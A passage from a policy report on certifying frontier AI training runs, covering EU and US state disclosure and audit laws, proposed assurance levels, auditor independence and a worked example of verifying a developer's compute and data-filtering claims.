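| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None directly, since they govern auditors | The state's Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; register of auditors by 1 January 2029 |

### What developers have to disclose

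The EU's AI Act has the most extensive requirements. Annex XI lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must document, including the number of operations used in training, the training time, and how the provider obtained and selected its data. The AI Office can request this documentation. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations or the provider learns that it will.

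These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for a misleading answer.

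A certificate could let the AI Office check the number of operations given in the documentation. It would help less with the public summary, because rights holders mostly want to know what the provider left out, and finding that out requires a record of every batch.

The American state laws set a higher threshold and have far fewer requirements about training. California, New York and Illinois share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI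 has also endorsed the states' template as the basis for a national standard.

New York's version, published by the New York State Senate, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This wording leaves some doubt about whether developers must count the computation used to generate and grade a model's attempts at training tasks. That computation can be a sizeable part of the total.

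The law doesn't require developers to report the number of operations. A developer must publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every two years, a large developer also files a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but it doesn't obviously ban a false count of operations.

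New York's new office could ask for the count, because it decides what information companies must include in the statement they file every two years. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. But a company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold won't file the statement. A certificate would be most useful for companies just under the threshold, but they have the least reason to supply one.

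Training data gets even less attention in these laws. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions an older law, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. AB 2013 doesn't set up a body to check the summaries.

### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to LegiScan's summary, the bill also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results (*IL SB0315*, 2026). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones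 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

A compliance audit covers only what the law and the developer's own framework require. If the developer commits in its framework to keeping the chain of thought out of every grader's input, the auditor has a reason to request those inputs. A commitment only to "manage risks during training" gives the auditor little to check. Developers therefore have some incentive to write vaguely, which regulators could counter by specifying which training claims a framework must contain.

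California has started with a law on auditors, approved by Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to describe their methods and show that they have the necessary expertise. The law states that nobody has to hire such an organisation, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

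The companion law sets rules for anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law.

Illinois developers will need auditors from the day California's criteria are due, a year before California must open its register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a Virginia commission is still studying how to license auditors. The first compulsory audits will probably begin with no settled standard for who is qualified to do them, let alone for how to check a training run.

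### AVERI's assurance levels

Two auditors can both sign a clean report after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. The paper comes from AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier developers, with co-authors from many other organisations. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

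| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about training | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's own statements about how it trains | Undisclosed runs; anything the company conceals |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data; records of how the company allocated its chips | Undisclosed runs; faults outside the samples |
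| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the training data; detailed logs and computation records with cryptographic proof of where they came from | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips, surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

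Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Level 2 auditors can find careless work and gaps between policy and practice, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The step to level 3 is the important one because auditors at that level should catch most deception, including large undisclosed training runs.

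Signed records made by the developer's own software fit best at level 2, because an auditor can sample them but can't rule out false entries. Rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training run makes a level 2 audit much stronger. So does statistically comparing the audited model with the one customers use, which the proposal includes at level 2.

The proposal puts proof of training at level 3, but a proof for one model isn't enough for an audit to reach that level, because the auditor also has to rule out secret runs. It puts hardware attestation at level 4, with inspections and destructive tests, which is sensible given the attacks on attestation keys.

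The levels apply to companies, partly to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". An auditor can correctly find that a flagship model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that only employees use. A training certificate for the flagship makes this mistake more likely. Under the proposal, certifications would also lapse when something important changes, and further training would clearly count.

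In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that level 3 was then very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought that, with enough investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Those dates look optimistic for the training evidence, because nobody has yet used any of the methods involved to certify a frontier training run.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

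At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want this because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 lets a verification organisation take market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the result doesn't affect the payment. An audit on those terms could reach level 2 but not level 3.

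A rule borrowed from accounting would limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This limit would be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with six clients that each pay the same amount gets 17% of its income from each, so it would need either other work or a higher limit.

Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding them all might leave too few. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them only during the audit.

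Auditors also need access to confidential information. The proposal borrows an arrangement from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential papers in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions that the information could influence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should infer that the withheld information would count against the company, as financial auditors do. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a technical alternative, in which secure hardware protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

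Evaluators could get better access if they were embedded in the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that American regulators already use this approach for large banks and nuclear power plants. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is present during a training run can copy the logs as they appear, before anybody has a reason to edit them.

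The value of these arrangements depends on their terms. OpenAI's promise to Apollo Research covers selected checkpoints and relevant training data, so OpenAI can still decide what to select and what is relevant. With a certificate listing the hash of every checkpoint, Apollo could at least count the ones it hadn't seen. The value of an embedded evaluator's opinion also depends on who pays the evaluator, whether the evaluator can publish without the company's consent, and whether the company can end the placement.

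The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the companies' goodwill too. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that appoints a weak auditor risks only its reputation.

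### One audit, worked through

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a new model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and kept laboratory methods for working with dangerous viruses out of the training data. The model has 300 billion parameters. The developer pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, then used 10 trillion generated tokens for reinforcement learning. The figures for this developer are invented.

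The auditor and the developer first agree on what the claims mean, including that generating and grading attempts counts toward the total. The usual formulas give 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 1.8 × 10²⁵ for the reinforcement-learning updates, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for generation and grading. The total is 8.4 × 10²⁵, so the claim is false only if the developer is hiding at least another 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

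The auditor then requests:

- a list of every run behind the released weights, including abandoned and merged ones, with the hash of each checkpoint
- the cluster's job logs, its power readings and the bills from every cloud company
- the hash-tree root of the dataset and the list of batches for each update
- every version of the data filter, with its scores and the documents it removed
- interviews with the engineers who ran the training and built the filter

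The company used 20,000 chips for 120 days. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have done 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is twice the threshold, so the auditor can't tell from the chip count alone whether the company stayed under it. The auditor reruns samples of the declared jobs on the same machines with nothing else running, and times them. At that speed, the declared work would have filled 97% of the 120 days. Running the chips at their peak for the remaining 3% would have added only 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 9.0 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

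The auditor also needs to know that the declared updates produced the model. The developer committed to checkpoints that divide pre-training into 1,000 intervals, and the auditor uses a public random number to choose 20 intervals to repeat. If 15% of the intervals are false, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one. At Olmo 3's price per operation, pre-training cost about $130 million, so repeating 2% of it costs $2.6 million, more than double the starting price of a level 2 audit.

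The interval checks and the timing check can each catch cheating that the other misses. If a developer put all its hidden training into one interval, 20 interval checks would find it only 2% of the time. But the extra 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would have occupied all 20,000 chips for about 23 days, and the timing check would show a gap of that length.

The hidden training could also have taken place on chips that the company didn't list. It would have needed about 11 million chip-hours, or $22 million at Olmo 3's price per chip-hour, so the auditor compares the list of chips with the company's payments, a check for which accounting may be more useful than cryptography.

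The auditor can check the data claim on the whole training set rather than a sample, because a filter with 100 million parameters can process all 30 trillion tokens for about $15,000. The auditor reruns the filter at the company's own site, and every document scores below the cut-off. This confirms that the developer applied the filter, but the rerun repeats any mistakes the filter made the first time.

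The auditor therefore tests the filter on 2,000 papers that virologists have identified as describing such methods, and the filter misses 100, or 5%. If it removed 950,000 such documents from the raw data, and the test papers are typical, about 50,000 remain. They are so rare among billions of documents that an auditor reading a random sample would almost certainly find none.

The auditor can't honestly sign a statement that the developer excluded these methods, but could sign the following:

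- On the listed chips, training took no more than 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations, including generation and grading.
- Twenty randomly chosen intervals of pre-training produced the recorded checkpoints.
- The named version of the filter scored every pre-training document below the stated cut-off. In a test, it missed 5% of the documents it was meant to catch.
- These statements apply only to the weights with the stated hash, and lapse if the developer trains them further.

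Much still depends on trusting the developer. Nobody repeated the other 980 intervals, and the account of the reinforcement learning rests on logs. An affiliate could have paid for chips that don't appear in the company's accounts. If an older model generated part of the training data, that data may include facts from the older model's own unfiltered training. The audit also doesn't establish whether the new model contains knowledge of how to work with dangerous viruses, so someone would have to test that.

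### Should certification be compulsory?

Supporters object to the conflict of interest in self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers compete on speed while also judging whether their own systems are safe enough to release. If audits are optional, careless companies gain an advantage over the careful ones that pay for them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

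The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares AI audits with financial ones. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, to show how much an auditor has to lose. The example is less reassuring than the coalition suggests, because that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving the books.

Opponents say that certification is premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, a California Chamber of Commerce representative argued that no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them would create distrust. California's long deadlines partly address this concern. The objection is stronger against compulsory training certificates, because researchers are still changing the methods from year to year and a law could lock in the wrong one.

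*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general dilemma that acting too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, since the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies some power to check the companies' claims. The paper also says that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

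A sensible compromise for training would be to require records before certificates. Hashing the data, code and checkpoints takes little compute, but it has to happen during the run. New York already requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. A similar duty for training logs would let auditors check old runs when better methods become available.

The cost depends on how much a law requires. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue, and even several million dollars a year is around 1%. Technical checks can be far more expensive. A recording program that slowed the $130 million run in the worked example by 19%, the slowdown measured for *Training Witnesses*, would add about $25 million. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would also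 cost the state agency $5–10 million a year.

Developers also worry, with some justification, that auditors could leak their secrets. An auditor with several frontier clients would hold the secrets of direct competitors and become an attractive target for spies. Working at the company's site and dividing sensitive material between auditors would reduce the damage from a leak. SB 813 makes poor cybersecurity a ground for suspending a verification organisation, but the secrets may already have leaked by then.

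The most serious objection to training certificates may be that they give false assurance. A customer who sees a certificate may take it to mean that the model is safe, when the auditor checked only a count of operations. Printing the exact claim and the assurance level on every certificate would help prevent this. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits turning into box-ticking, and warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. SB 813 avoids this by making an audit under its standards relevant, but not decisive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

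Compulsory certification could entrench large firms, because a fixed cost burdens small firms more. The state laws therefore exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the strictest duties. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products. A company like that could raise billions of dollars, train a model above the threshold, and owe Illinois no audit because it had sold nothing. A test based on spending on computation would cover such a company and still exempt small firms.

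Governments could also require audits only for the AI they buy, starting with health and defence. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as a middle way. It would create work for auditors and build experience with standards, but it wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to governments.

### Agreements between states

Level 4 is meant to be "treaty-grade", and Brundage and colleagues think verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require it. An inspector from a rival state may be under orders to collect secrets, whereas a domestic auditor who leaks one can lose a licence or face a lawsuit.

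The information that would prove compliance is often the information a state most wants to hide, a problem arms-control researchers call the transparency-security trade-off. Rivals would not accept the audit in the worked example, because the auditor read the entire dataset, loaded the model's checkpoints and went through the company's payments.

The smaller the share of false training records, the more checks it takes to find one, and the higher the risk of exposing a secret. Suppose each check independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing a valuable secret. If 10% of a country's training records are false, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record and a 3% chance of exposing a secret. If only 1% are false, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one, and the chance of exposing a secret rises to 26%.

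The parties can improve these odds by making each check reveal less. Zero-knowledge proofs would be ideal if they required little enough computation, and repeating computations in sealed rooms is an alternative. Brundage and colleagues also suggest data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. A diode could send a small, agreed set of measurements out of a data centre without letting the other side send commands in. Using several inspection teams that share no equipment or staff would make it harder to deceive or corrupt them all. Rewards for whistleblowers might expose chips that no instrument was monitoring.

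The parties to an agreement can also choose what to verify. Inspectors can check a limit on computation largely from chips, timings and traffic, without reading the data or the weights. To check that a country excluded a class of data, they must search the data, and both sides must agree on a filter that itself describes what they consider dangerous. A first agreement would therefore be easier to verify if it limited only the amount of training, not its content. Setting the limit so that only large violations matter would require fewer checks and so put fewer secrets at risk.
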